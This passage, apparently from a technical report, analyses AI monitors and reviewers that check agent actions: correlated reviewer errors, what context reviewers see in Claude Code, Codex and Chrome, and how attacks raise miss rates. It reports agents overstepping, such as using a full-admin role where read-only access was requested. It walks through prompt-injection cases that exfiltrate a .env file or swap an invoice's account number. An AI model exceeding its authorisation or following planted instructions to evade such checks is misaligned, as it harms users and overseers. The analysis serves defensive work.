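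The independence assumption was more accurate in the maths experiment, where a user insisted on a wrong answer and GPT-4o-mini often agreed. The first estimator gave 15.5%, close to the observed 15.6%. The checkers were given only the problem and the final answer, so many of the wrong answers may have been the same number and therefore equally hard to judge.

Watts and Sokol extend their curves for the password task to a failure rate of one in a trillion, at 41 times the cost of an unchecked reply under the first estimator and 160 times under the second. This extrapolation is unreliable because it is based on only 11 leaks, all from one prompt. If one reply in a thousand were a leak that checkers approved as readily as a safe reply, no number of checkers could bring the failure rate much below one in a thousand. A sample of 50 replies would contain no such leak about 95% of the time.

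Their proof that failures become exponentially rarer as cost increases also assumes that, of all possible replies, the one checkers approve most often is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this. An attacker who can try many prompts has good reason to look for one where the assumption is false.

### Another model from the same family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of ordinary problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. The models answered the problems, then judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

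Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. The stronger reasoning models improved accuracy very little by checking their own answers, somewhat more by checking answers from another model in their family, and most by checking answers from a different family. Even among 108 pairs of models from different families, reviewers accepted more wrong answers when the two models usually wrote similar solutions.

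Lu and colleagues suggest that models favour reasoning that resembles their own. They also give a simpler reason why a second check might add little. If a model has already checked its answer while writing it, the remaining mistakes are the ones it failed to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

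A reviewer might also accept its own mistakes because it accepts nearly everything. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test that separates this general leniency from a specific tendency to accept its own errors, using questions about medical images. Six models each judge every wrong answer that any of the six produced. A statistical model then estimates how much more readily a reviewer accepts its own errors, after controlling for its general leniency, the model that wrote the answer and the question. The same design would suit harmful outputs produced under attack, although a higher acceptance rate for a reviewer's own outputs could still come from either shared gaps or a familiar style.

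### Models from different companies

Using a different company's model avoids the most obvious overlap, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that considerable overlap remains. They took models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
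|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models can easily exceed the random baseline, because one tempting wrong option would make even unrelated models agree, so the differences between pairs are more useful. On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. An operator who replaces one leading model with another company's leading model may therefore find that their errors differ less than expected.

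Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

One measure of correlated failure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It matters for review because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer may accept it. The measure does not show how often both models fail on the same question, and it cannot be used for yes-or-no verdicts, where two wrong verdicts are always the same. Kim and colleagues simulated review by marking each model's answers against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The researchers recommend checking each pair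 of models against correct answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offer a measure that accounts for both accuracy and the choice of wrong answer. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. The first step is the observed agreement, which is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns:

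$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$. The second step is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, then

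$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

CAPA is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as independent models would and 1 for complete agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are fully certain of every answer. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, and they choose the same wrong option on 8 of those 12. Observed agreement is 0.80, expected agreement is about 0.65, and CAPA is about 0.42. CAPA would be about 0.54 if they chose the same wrong option on all 12 questions and about 0.19 if they did so on none. Phi would be 0.50 in every case because it doesn't depend on which wrong option the models choose. A definite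 yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, so CAPA loses this advantage for such verdicts and equals phi when the two error rates are the same.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA, a measure of model similarity, to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since better models deserve higher scores, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for it.

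In one case, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend. The data cover multiple-choice questions and older models, and the study does not establish that similarity causes the judges' favouritism.

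### Panels of different models

If one reviewer from another company shares some blind spots with the generator, an operator might hope that a panel from many companies would cover them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and similar questions. The average phi between pairs of models was 0.391 on the main set. Applying the earlier formula for repeated runs to judges gives

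$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18$$

so for estimating an average, nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. An unlimited panel with the same average phi would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% expected from independent judges.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to the difficulty of the questions, far less than the share of correlation that Alotaibi and colleagues attributed to difficulty. The two studies measured difficulty differently, and Kohli's measure, the amount of disagreement among 100 people, may be a poor guide to what models find hard. Kohli also used the majority opinion of those people as the correct label and deliberately included ambiguous questions, so some shared errors may be different readings of a question rather than mistakes.

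Estimates for other sets of judges are somewhat higher. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten openly available judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. It also finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove the shared errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions written for Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was not possible to tell which one by majority vote.

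| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, third set | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The best model was identified from the same results used to measure its lead, which slightly overstates that lead. The gaps of more than six points are too large for this to explain them entirely.

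A panel of reviewers can block an output when any member objects, rather than by majority vote, so that one good reviewer among several poor ones is enough to stop a harmful output. This rule causes more false alarms. If 15 reviewers each flagged 1% of harmless outputs independently, the panel would flag 14%. That figure would be lower if their false alarms were correlated, so similar reviewers do less damage when they wrongly flag harmless outputs.

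Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that models clustered by ability rather than by the company that made them. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it seems, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, while for two that are each right 58% of the time the minimum is 16%.

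Code allows a more detailed test because a program either passes or fails each input. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Like Knight and Leveson, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if the solutions failed independently. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among three or five of the rest.

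Voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. They also calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent failures each kind of panel achieved:

| Programs in the panel | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| With one prompting method | 41% | 42% |
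| With at least two prompting methods | 44% | 44% |

Using different models therefore helped much more than asking in different ways. But the most reliable pair of models solved 97% of problems, fewer than the 98% that one of the two solved alone.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models, which seems to contradict Kim and Goel. But the studies used different measures, as Nogueira and colleagues counted which tests programs failed, not which wrong answers they gave. Part of the contrast may also come from the limit on phi when failure rates differ, because a strong model and a weak one can seem diverse when they differ only in quality.

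### A check of another kind

A reviewer with a different prompt or supplier is still a language model that reads and judges text. A rule layer works differently, and in Yang's test its misses were nearly unrelated to those of the language-model judges. Hostile text cannot persuade a rule layer, but an attacker who knows the rules can still work around them.

Lu and colleagues found that reviewing helped more with Sudoku and mathematics, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, than with factual questions, where checking requires the same knowledge. This suggests that other kinds of check should also be most useful where checking is easier than answering. In the invoice example, ordinary code can easily compare the account number with a stored supplier record, but deciding whether a polite note about a change of bank is honest takes much the same judgement that the agent has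 already failed to show. An operator who can replace part of that decision with a comparison against records gains a check that doesn't share the generator's training.

### From ordinary errors to attacks

An operator can easily compare two models' ordinary errors, often from published results. But two models that make different errors on law exams or programming problems may still fail on the same attacks.

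How often two models make the same ordinary mistakes may not predict how often the same attacks fool both. Ordinary mistakes often come from missing knowledge, while a jailbreak exploits the way a model handles instructions, so two models could share many factual errors and still have been trained to resist different attacks. Two models that rarely make the same mistakes on random questions may also share a weakness that only an attacker would look for.

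Programs can fail in different patterns and still share a fault. In the code study, 34 faulty programs for one problem failed in 16 different patterns, but when Nogueira and colleagues read them, they found that most had the same underlying fault. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Someone who understood the fault could presumably write inputs that made many of them fail at once.

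They also report that failures became more alike on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Their score rose from 2.04 on typical inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the score equals phi multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests. With 10 typical tests and about 21 edge cases per problem, the scores correspond to phi values of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. Most of the rise therefore comes from having more edge cases than typical tests, and the evidence that failures become more alike on hard inputs is weaker than it looks.

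The closest evidence from attacks is still the work of Angell and colleagues on jailbreaks that transfer between models. Similarity between models correlated more strongly with transfer among models with at least 14 billion parameters than in the full set. They also showed that an attacker can exploit similarity. New attacks developed on one of their imitating models worked better against the model it imitated than attacks developed on it before the imitation training. A reviewer that an attacker cannot inspect may still be vulnerable if the attacker can collect enough of its ordinary outputs to train an imitation.

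Angell and colleagues did not test reviewers, however, and none of these studies measures both a generator and reviewer's similarity on ordinary questions and the same pair's conditional miss rate under attack. They also don't show whether the relationship between the two holds when the attacker revises the attack against both models. A researcher could test this by pairing each of several generators with each of several reviewers and adjusting for each reviewer's general miss rate as *Verification Mirage* does.

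For now, high similarity on ordinary questions is a reason to be suspicious of a model and reviewer pair, and low similarity is a reason to test the pair, but neither can replace testing it under attack.

### A capable reviewer or a different one

The choice of reviewer should depend on each candidate's miss rate on the harmful cases that would otherwise get through. Neither capability nor difference from the generator is enough to decide, because the most capable candidate may resemble the generator and the most different one may be weak.

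Suppose an existing check misses 20% of harmful outputs. A strong candidate reviewer misses only 10%, but its misses correlate with the existing check's (phi = 0.5). Together they miss 8% of harmful outputs, so the strong candidate catches only 60% of those the existing check misses. A weaker candidate that misses 25%, independently of the existing check, lowers the joint miss rate to 5%. With independent misses, the weaker candidate is the better choice as long as its own miss rate is below 40%.

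A large enough advantage in capability can outweigh correlation. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 and Haiku's failures overlapped heavily, yet the two jointly missed about as few actions as the rule layer and Opus did, at least when requests for human review count as catches.

A weak reviewer has further disadvantages under attack. It may fail to understand a disguised output that a stronger model could decipher, and it may be easier to manipulate with hostile text. A strong model from another family is therefore a sensible first choice, and a different kind of check is a sensible next addition. Lu and colleagues' results support the first choice for ordinary problems, where stronger models gained the most from reviewing other families' answers.

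### Comparing candidates on the existing system's misses

To choose a reviewer, the tester collects harmful outputs that the existing system lets through, has every candidate judge them, and prefers the candidate that catches the most at an acceptable false-alarm rate. If there is no reviewer yet, the tester collects the harmful outputs that the generator produces under attack.

In a hypothetical test, a generator produces 200 harmful outputs and its current reviewer passes 40 of them. The tester sets every candidate reviewer to flag 1% of harmless outputs.

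| Candidate | Misses among all 200 | Catches among the 40 | Joint misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reviewer, asked again | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Larger model from the reviewer's family | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Model from another company | 30 | 27 | 13 |
| Narrow rule layer | 120 | 20 | 20 |

The larger model from the same family misses the fewest of the 200 outputs, but the model from another company would be a more useful addition. The rule layer misses six times as many outputs as the larger model but would be almost as useful an addition.

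The comparison should include a second verdict from the current reviewer as a baseline. Some of the 40 missed cases got through only by chance, so any candidate will catch a few of them. The current reviewer would catch 8 on a second try, so a candidate should get credit for being different only if it catches more than 8.

Forty cases is a small sample for choosing between good candidates. The model from another company caught five more than the larger model, but it might have caught 11 cases alone, and the larger model 6. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Manrique and colleagues used McNemar's test, which makes this kind of case-by-case comparison, and found several of their leading models statistically indistinguishable.

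Choosing the reviewer with the best test score favours candidates that got lucky on the test. If five candidates would each catch half of the model's bad outputs in the long run, the best scorer on a test of 20 would be expected to catch about 63% of them. The tester should choose a reviewer using one set of attacks and estimate its miss rate on another.

If the operator can add two reviewers, the tester should choose the second by repeating the comparison on the 13 outputs that the first one missed, rather than taking the two highest scores from the table. The larger model may have caught nearly the same cases as the model from another company, while the rule layer may catch several that both missed.

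Lu and colleagues recommend scoring the generator and reviewer as a pair, using what they call verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This is a good measure for ordinary problem solving, where the mix of right and wrong answers is fairly stable, but an attacker can change the mix. A reviewer that passes 20% of harmful outputs and 98% of harmless ones has a gain of 0.8 percentage points if 1% of outputs are harmful and 22 points if 30% are. Reporting the miss and false-alarm rates separately avoids this problem.

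The 40 outputs also favour every new candidate because they come from attacks that succeeded against the current system, and nobody revised those attacks to defeat the candidates. Once an operator installs the model from another company, attackers will start to work on it too. The tester should therefore repeat the adaptive attack with each leading candidate in place and choose the one with the fewest joint misses. If the model from another company then leaves 30 joint misses and the rule layer leaves 22, the rule layer is the better choice, even though it did worse in the table.

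## Choosing what the reviewer is shown

A reviewer's verdict on an action can depend on what else it reads. If the action is a payment, the user's request helps the reviewer judge whether the user wanted it, and the invoice lets the reviewer check the account number. But either could also contain text that an attacker wrote to change the verdict. An operator has to decide which parts of a case the reviewer needs, and consider who could have written them.

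### Four views of the same case

| What the reviewer reads | What it can check | Where hostile text could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Whether the reply or command is harmful on its face | Anything the generator wrote |
| Request and output | Whether the reply is harmful as an answer to that request | The request and the reply |
| Request and proposed actions | Whether the user authorised the transfer | The request, and text inside the command |
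| Full record | Also whether the account number matches the invoice | All of these, plus the invoice and the agent's explanations |

The first two views suit chat services, and the last two suit agents. The request carries a different risk in each setting because in a jailbreak it is the hostile text, whereas in an indirect prompt injection it is the best evidence of what the agent should be doing.

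For chat, Cunningham and colleagues found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query when one classifier read the prompt and the reply together. They used the existing input classifier, without training a special model, and had it continue reading as the reply was generated. That classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced, which increased the whole system's compute by about 50%, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger reviewer rather than the added context.

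Attackers took 100 hours to find a jailbreak that answered all eight target questions against the combined classifier, and an average of 27 hours for each of the four they found against the separate classifiers. The 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak, though, and the rates per query were similar, at one in 226,000 for the combined classifier and about one in 174,000 for the separate ones.

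More context also helps a reviewer that looks for ordinary mistakes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reported that OpenAI's code reviewer did much better when it could read the project's whole code repository than when it read only the changed lines, though presumably nobody had written those repositories to mislead it.

Extra text can do harm even without an attacker, as She and colleagues found with harmless Wikipedia passages. When the reviewers judged replies, passages relevant to the question changed more verdicts than random ones for four of the five models. This is discouraging, because most of what an agent reads is relevant to its task. Having the models reason for longer, or prompting them to take account of the added passages, helped only slightly.

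### What auto mode's reviewer reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company chose the third view for its coding agent. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations it proposes. Claude Code removes everything the agent writes about those operations and everything its tools return, such as file contents, web pages and the output of earlier commands.

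Removing the agent's explanations addresses the relayed-text route, because the reviewer no longer sees justifications for a bad action, such as a claim that the user had already approved it. Removing the tool outputs addresses the shared-text route, because planted instructions usually enter the record through those outputs.

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a review. Most commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to the reviewer, which is instructed to judge what an action would do. If the agent proposes to run a script it has written, the reviewer has to consider what the script contains. The reviewer also has to treat anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of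 them.

The user's request and the model's command are often all a reviewer needs to catch a problem. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the reviewer caught Claude trying to use a role with full administrative control.

### One planted instruction, followed through

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing program, and a file in the project contains a planted instruction to send the .env file to an outside web address for "validation". A .env file usually holds passwords and access keys.

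The agent reads the file without needing approval. Before the contents reach the agent, a separate detector scans them for attempts to take control of it. If the detector finds one, it leaves the text in place but adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should keep to the user's request.

The detector may miss the instruction, or the agent may follow it despite the warning. The agent then proposes a command that would send the passwords to the outside address. The reviewer receives the user's request and the command, but not the file or the agent's reasons. Nothing in the request authorises sending secrets to an address the user never mentioned, so the reviewer should block the command.

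Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions.

The reviewer can object to an attack it has never seen because it only has to decide whether the user authorised the action, not why the agent proposed it. The same check would apply if the agent had made an honest mistake.

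The invoice attack is harder to stop this way. A user who asks an agent to pay the invoices in a mailbox has authorised transfers, and the account number comes from an invoice that the reviewer cannot read. Isolation is less effective the more the harmful action resembles what the user asked for, and it is least effective when the attacker only has to change a detail of an action the user requested.

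Anthropic argues that the detector and the reviewer together are much harder to defeat than either alone, because an attack has to escape the detector, hijack the agent and still produce an action that looks authorised. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figure for how often the same attack defeats both. An invoice with a changed account number and a polite note might defeat both, because it contains no obvious command for the detector to find and leads to a transfer that looks authorised.

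### When one agent hands work to another

A Claude Code agent can give part of its work to a subagent, which does the task and reports back. In the subagent's record, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message. If an attacker has hijacked the first agent, the harmful task will look like a user's request to a reviewer that relies on the user's messages.

The reviewer checks the task before the subagent starts, while the record still shows that the agent chose it. It also checks the subagent's actions as it works. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer rechecks everything it did, because the subagent may have read hostile text along the way. If the reviewer objects at this stage, Claude Code still delivers the results, but with a warning.

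According to Anthropic's documentation, this last check now also covers the subagent's final report. The report is free text from an agent that may have read hostile material, so the reviewer sees the kind of explanation that Claude Code otherwise removes. The reviewer probably has to read it, since the first agent will act on it, but a favourable verdict on the report deserves less trust than one on a command shown without explanation.

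### What the narrower view gains and loses

Anthropic chose to show the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and compared this view with two others. When the reviewer also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it read only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions than with either of the other views, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

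Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own account to affect the verdict. Results from She and colleagues with harmless passages fit the first part of that explanation. But Anthropic published no figures for the alternatives, and its set of overeager actions has only 52 cases, so each one changes the result by about two percentage points. In these cases, the agent overstepped without being attacked. They are some evidence that the narrow view helps catch an agent's mistakes, but the argument that it resists planted text rests mainly on the design.

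OpenAI gives the reviewer in Codex nearly the full record: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the action that needs approval. The reviewer does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information without changing anything, though it rarely does. A reviewer with this view could trace an account number back to an invoice, but it could also read the instructions planted there.

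Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic used different cases, so we can't tell from the two companies' results which one gives its reviewer the better view. The Trajectory Labs test doesn't settle this either, because Claude Code's reviewer had almost nothing to catch.

The main drawback of the narrow view is that it does not show the reviewer where a value came from. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback because the narrow view helps the reviewer resist planted instructions.

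Missing context also causes false alarms. For example, Claude Code's reviewer blocks a command to delete a folder if the command refers to the folder through a variable whose value the reviewer cannot see. The agent can resolve this by writing the actual path into the command. This is a good fix because the reviewer then reads the same path that the computer will delete and does not have to rely on the agent's account.

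A user's restrictions can disappear too. If a user tells the agent early in a long session not to deploy anything, the reviewer enforces that restriction by rereading the message at each check. Claude Code shortens long records, and if it drops that message, the reviewer can no longer enforce it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### Adding facts without adding free text

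After Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it back some context about its surroundings, including whether a repository is public, the state of the work in it, and rules for handling sensitive data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after these changes, as described earlier.

Such facts matter because the same command can be routine or harmful. Uploading code to a team's private repository is ordinary work, but uploading it to a public one may be a leak. A command that resets a project does little damage if there is no unsaved work. Before such a command runs, Claude Code itself checks the project and reports to the reviewer whether it contains changes the user has not yet committed.

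Showing the reviewer the result of a software check can be safer than showing it the tool's full output. Ordinary software runs the check, so a hijacked agent cannot invent the result. The result also has only a few possible values, such as "public" or "private", so an attacker might make it wrong but cannot use it to give the reviewer instructions. A list of changed files would be riskier, because the attacker may have chosen the file names.

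The reviewer can also be given context written by a trusted person, such as an operator's prose description of which repositories, web domains and storage services belong to the organisation. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the reviewer ignores such descriptions when they come from settings files inside the project folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions.

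The reviewer does, however, read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent that projects often keep in that same folder. This is convenient because one rule, such as a ban on a certain command, applies to both models. But someone who opens a stranger's project may give both models text that the stranger wrote, which partly restores the risk that the same text misleads both.

Anthropic describes these inputs only for reviews that Claude Code itself requests. In many sessions, a server now reviews actions as part of the agent's own model requests, and the reviewer may receive different inputs.

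The reviewer could also receive the result of the supplier-record comparison suggested earlier as a fixed value instead of free text. Ordinary code would return only "same", "different" or "no record", which would give the reviewer the fact it most needs without showing it the invoice.

### The action checker in Chrome

Google made a similar choice for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a reviewer called the User Alignment Critic, which decides whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. It reads metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker concedes that the critic therefore has less context, but points out that its job is simpler than the agent's.

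Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic directly. The agent reads the page before proposing each action, so the page may still influence the metadata, for instance through a web address the agent proposes to visit.

Chrome has other protections around the critic. A separate classifier checks every page for planted instructions while the agent plans its next step, and it can stop an action that results from them, whereas Claude Code's detector only warns the agent. Another check, which like the critic reads no untrusted web content, decides which websites are relevant to the task, and the browser restricts the agent to those. Before a purchase or payment, the agent tries to get the user's permission or asks the user to complete the step. This gives the user a chance to catch the harmful transfer that looks authorised, although the user may not recognise the thief's account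 number either.

In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the critic as reading only metadata. Neither account gives the critic's miss rate. Chrome is therefore evidence that a second company found this design practical, but we can learn little from it about how many attacks the design stops.

### Where isolation stops helping

Keeping hostile text away from the reviewer does not prevent mistakes that both models make without any prompting. In August 2026, an outside researcher exploited such a mistake to get hostile code to run under auto mode, in the attack that Willison described.

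Isolation also depends on the user's messages being safe to read. They are not safe in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. They can also be unsafe when an honest user pastes a stranger's email into the chat and asks the agent to deal with it, because the email then reaches the reviewer as part of a user message.

Finally, the reviewer has to read whatever it judges, and a hijacked agent may have written it. Claude Code removes the agent's description of a command, but the command itself can contain a long message or a whole script, including text written to influence the reviewer. In a chat service, the entire output is free text. An operator can reduce this risk for simple actions, such as by giving the reviewer only the amount and account number of a payment. A script is harder to reduce to a few fields because the reviewer needs to know what it does.

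### Asking again with a false premise

Even an isolated reviewer may read some hostile text, so an operator needs a way to notice when that text has determined the verdict. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) proposed repeating the review with a fact deliberately changed. They studied automated marking, in which a language model compares a submitted answer with the correct one.

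They define a blind attack as a way of writing submissions that makes the verdict independent of the correct answer. If $q$ is the question, $\hat a$ the submission, $a$ the correct answer and $V$ the verdict, then

$$V(q,\hat a,a)\perp a \mid q,\hat a$$

which means that once the question and the submission are fixed, changing the correct answer does not change how likely the model is to approve.

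To detect this, the system marks each submission a second time against an unrelated false answer, such as "Penguin" where the question asks for the name of a band. A correct submission should pass the first marking and fail the second. If a submission passes both, the system reports an attack.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack that reworded the question without answering it. With ordinary marking alone, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, accepted 99.8% of the attacks. With the second marking, it identified nearly all the attacks and still accepted 98.5% of the correct answers.

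Weaker models did much worse. The published scores imply that GPT-3.5-turbo identified only about 41% of the attacks. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 89% of correct answers under ordinary marking but only 20% with the second marking added, apparently because it often approved correct answers against the false answer too.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. The instructions for ordinary marking told the model to approve a submission that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does, so the attacks may have succeeded because the models followed their instructions. The instructions for the second marking explicitly told the model to approve paraphrases of the question, which made it partly a test for paraphrases. The high detection rates therefore do not show how well the method would detect planted instructions. Liu and colleagues left those out of the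 main test because modern models had resisted them fairly well in early trials.

The idea could still be useful for reviewing actions. Actions have no correct answer to replace, but the operator can instead replace the user's request with one that clearly forbids the action. In the invoice example, the real request is to pay the invoices in the mailbox, and the false one could be to list them without paying any.

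| Verdict with the real request | Verdict with the false request | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Block | The verdict depends on the request, as it should |
| Allow | Allow | Something other than the request may have determined the verdict |
| Block | Not needed | The transfer does not go ahead |

Comparing reviews under two different user requests only works for actions that depend on the user's permission. A reviewer should let the agent open the mailbox under either request, so two approvals of that action would not be evidence of manipulation. A careless reviewer can also approve a forbidden transfer without being manipulated, so the operator should first measure how often this happens on harmless cases. The second review takes more compute, but the operator could reserve it for risky actions that the first review allowed.

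An attacker who knows about the check might find text that affects only the first review. The check also cannot detect a shared blind spot. A reviewer that accepts a false note in the invoice about a change of bank will allow the transfer under the real request and block it under the false one, just as it would with a genuine invoice.

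## Using the reviewer's verdict as one signal among several

A reviewer's verdict changes the estimated chance that an action is harmful, and the reviewer's miss and false-alarm rates determine by how much. With realistic rates, an objection is strong evidence of harm, but an approval is weaker evidence of safety, and an attacker can weaken it further. An operator can therefore stop actions the reviewer objects to without releasing every action it approves.

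### Why a flag and a pass carry different weight

The likelihood ratio of a verdict is the share of harmful actions that receive it divided by the share of harmless actions that receive it. If $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$LR_{\text{flag}}=\frac{1-m}{f}\qquad LR_{\text{pass}}=\frac{m}{1-f}$$

The operator starts with the odds that an action is harmful and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio for the reviewer's verdict. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

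Anthropic reports that auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by about 208 (0.83 ÷ 0.004), and a pass multiplies them by about 0.17 (0.17 ÷ 0.996). If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful (odds of 1 to 999), a flag raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 17%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.02%. About five out of six flagged actions are still harmless, because harmless actions are so much more common.

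The miss rate is the less reliable of the two. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 harmful actions (17%), which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The sample also consists of cases where an agent overstepped on its own, so it provides little evidence about attacks.

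### What an attack does to the two ratios

Suppose an attack raises the miss rate to 60%, and then suppose it also raises the false-alarm rate to 5%. Both figures are illustrative.

| Rates | Chance of harm after a flag | Chance of harm after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Published: 17% misses, 0.4% false alarms | 17% | 0.02% |
| 60% misses, 0.4% false alarms | 9% | 0.06% |
| 60% misses, 5% false alarms | 0.8% | 0.06% |

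When the reviewer misses more harmful actions, a flag is only about half as strong as evidence, but it still makes harm about 90 times as likely as it was before the review. A pass now lowers the chance of harm only from 0.10% to 0.06%. The ratio for a pass is almost proportional to the miss rate, which the attacker is trying to raise, while the ratio for a flag depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. An operator can measure false alarms on thousands of ordinary actions.

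Attackers can also provoke false alarms, for instance with harmless material that looks suspicious. In the last row, fewer than one flag in 100 is real, and staff who read the flags will soon stop expecting to find anything.

A 60% miss rate is plausible. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that had a clear purpose but left the permitted scope or risk unclear. No attacker was involved. Of the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratios are 0.93 for a flag and 1.03 for a pass, so neither verdict was useful for telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because the workloads differ.

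The starting odds also change under attack. If a detector has already found planted instructions in a session, the chance that the next risky action is harmful might be 10% instead of 0.1%. At a 60% miss rate, a pass from the reviewer would lower that only to about 6%. The relevant miss rate is the conditional miss rate under attack.

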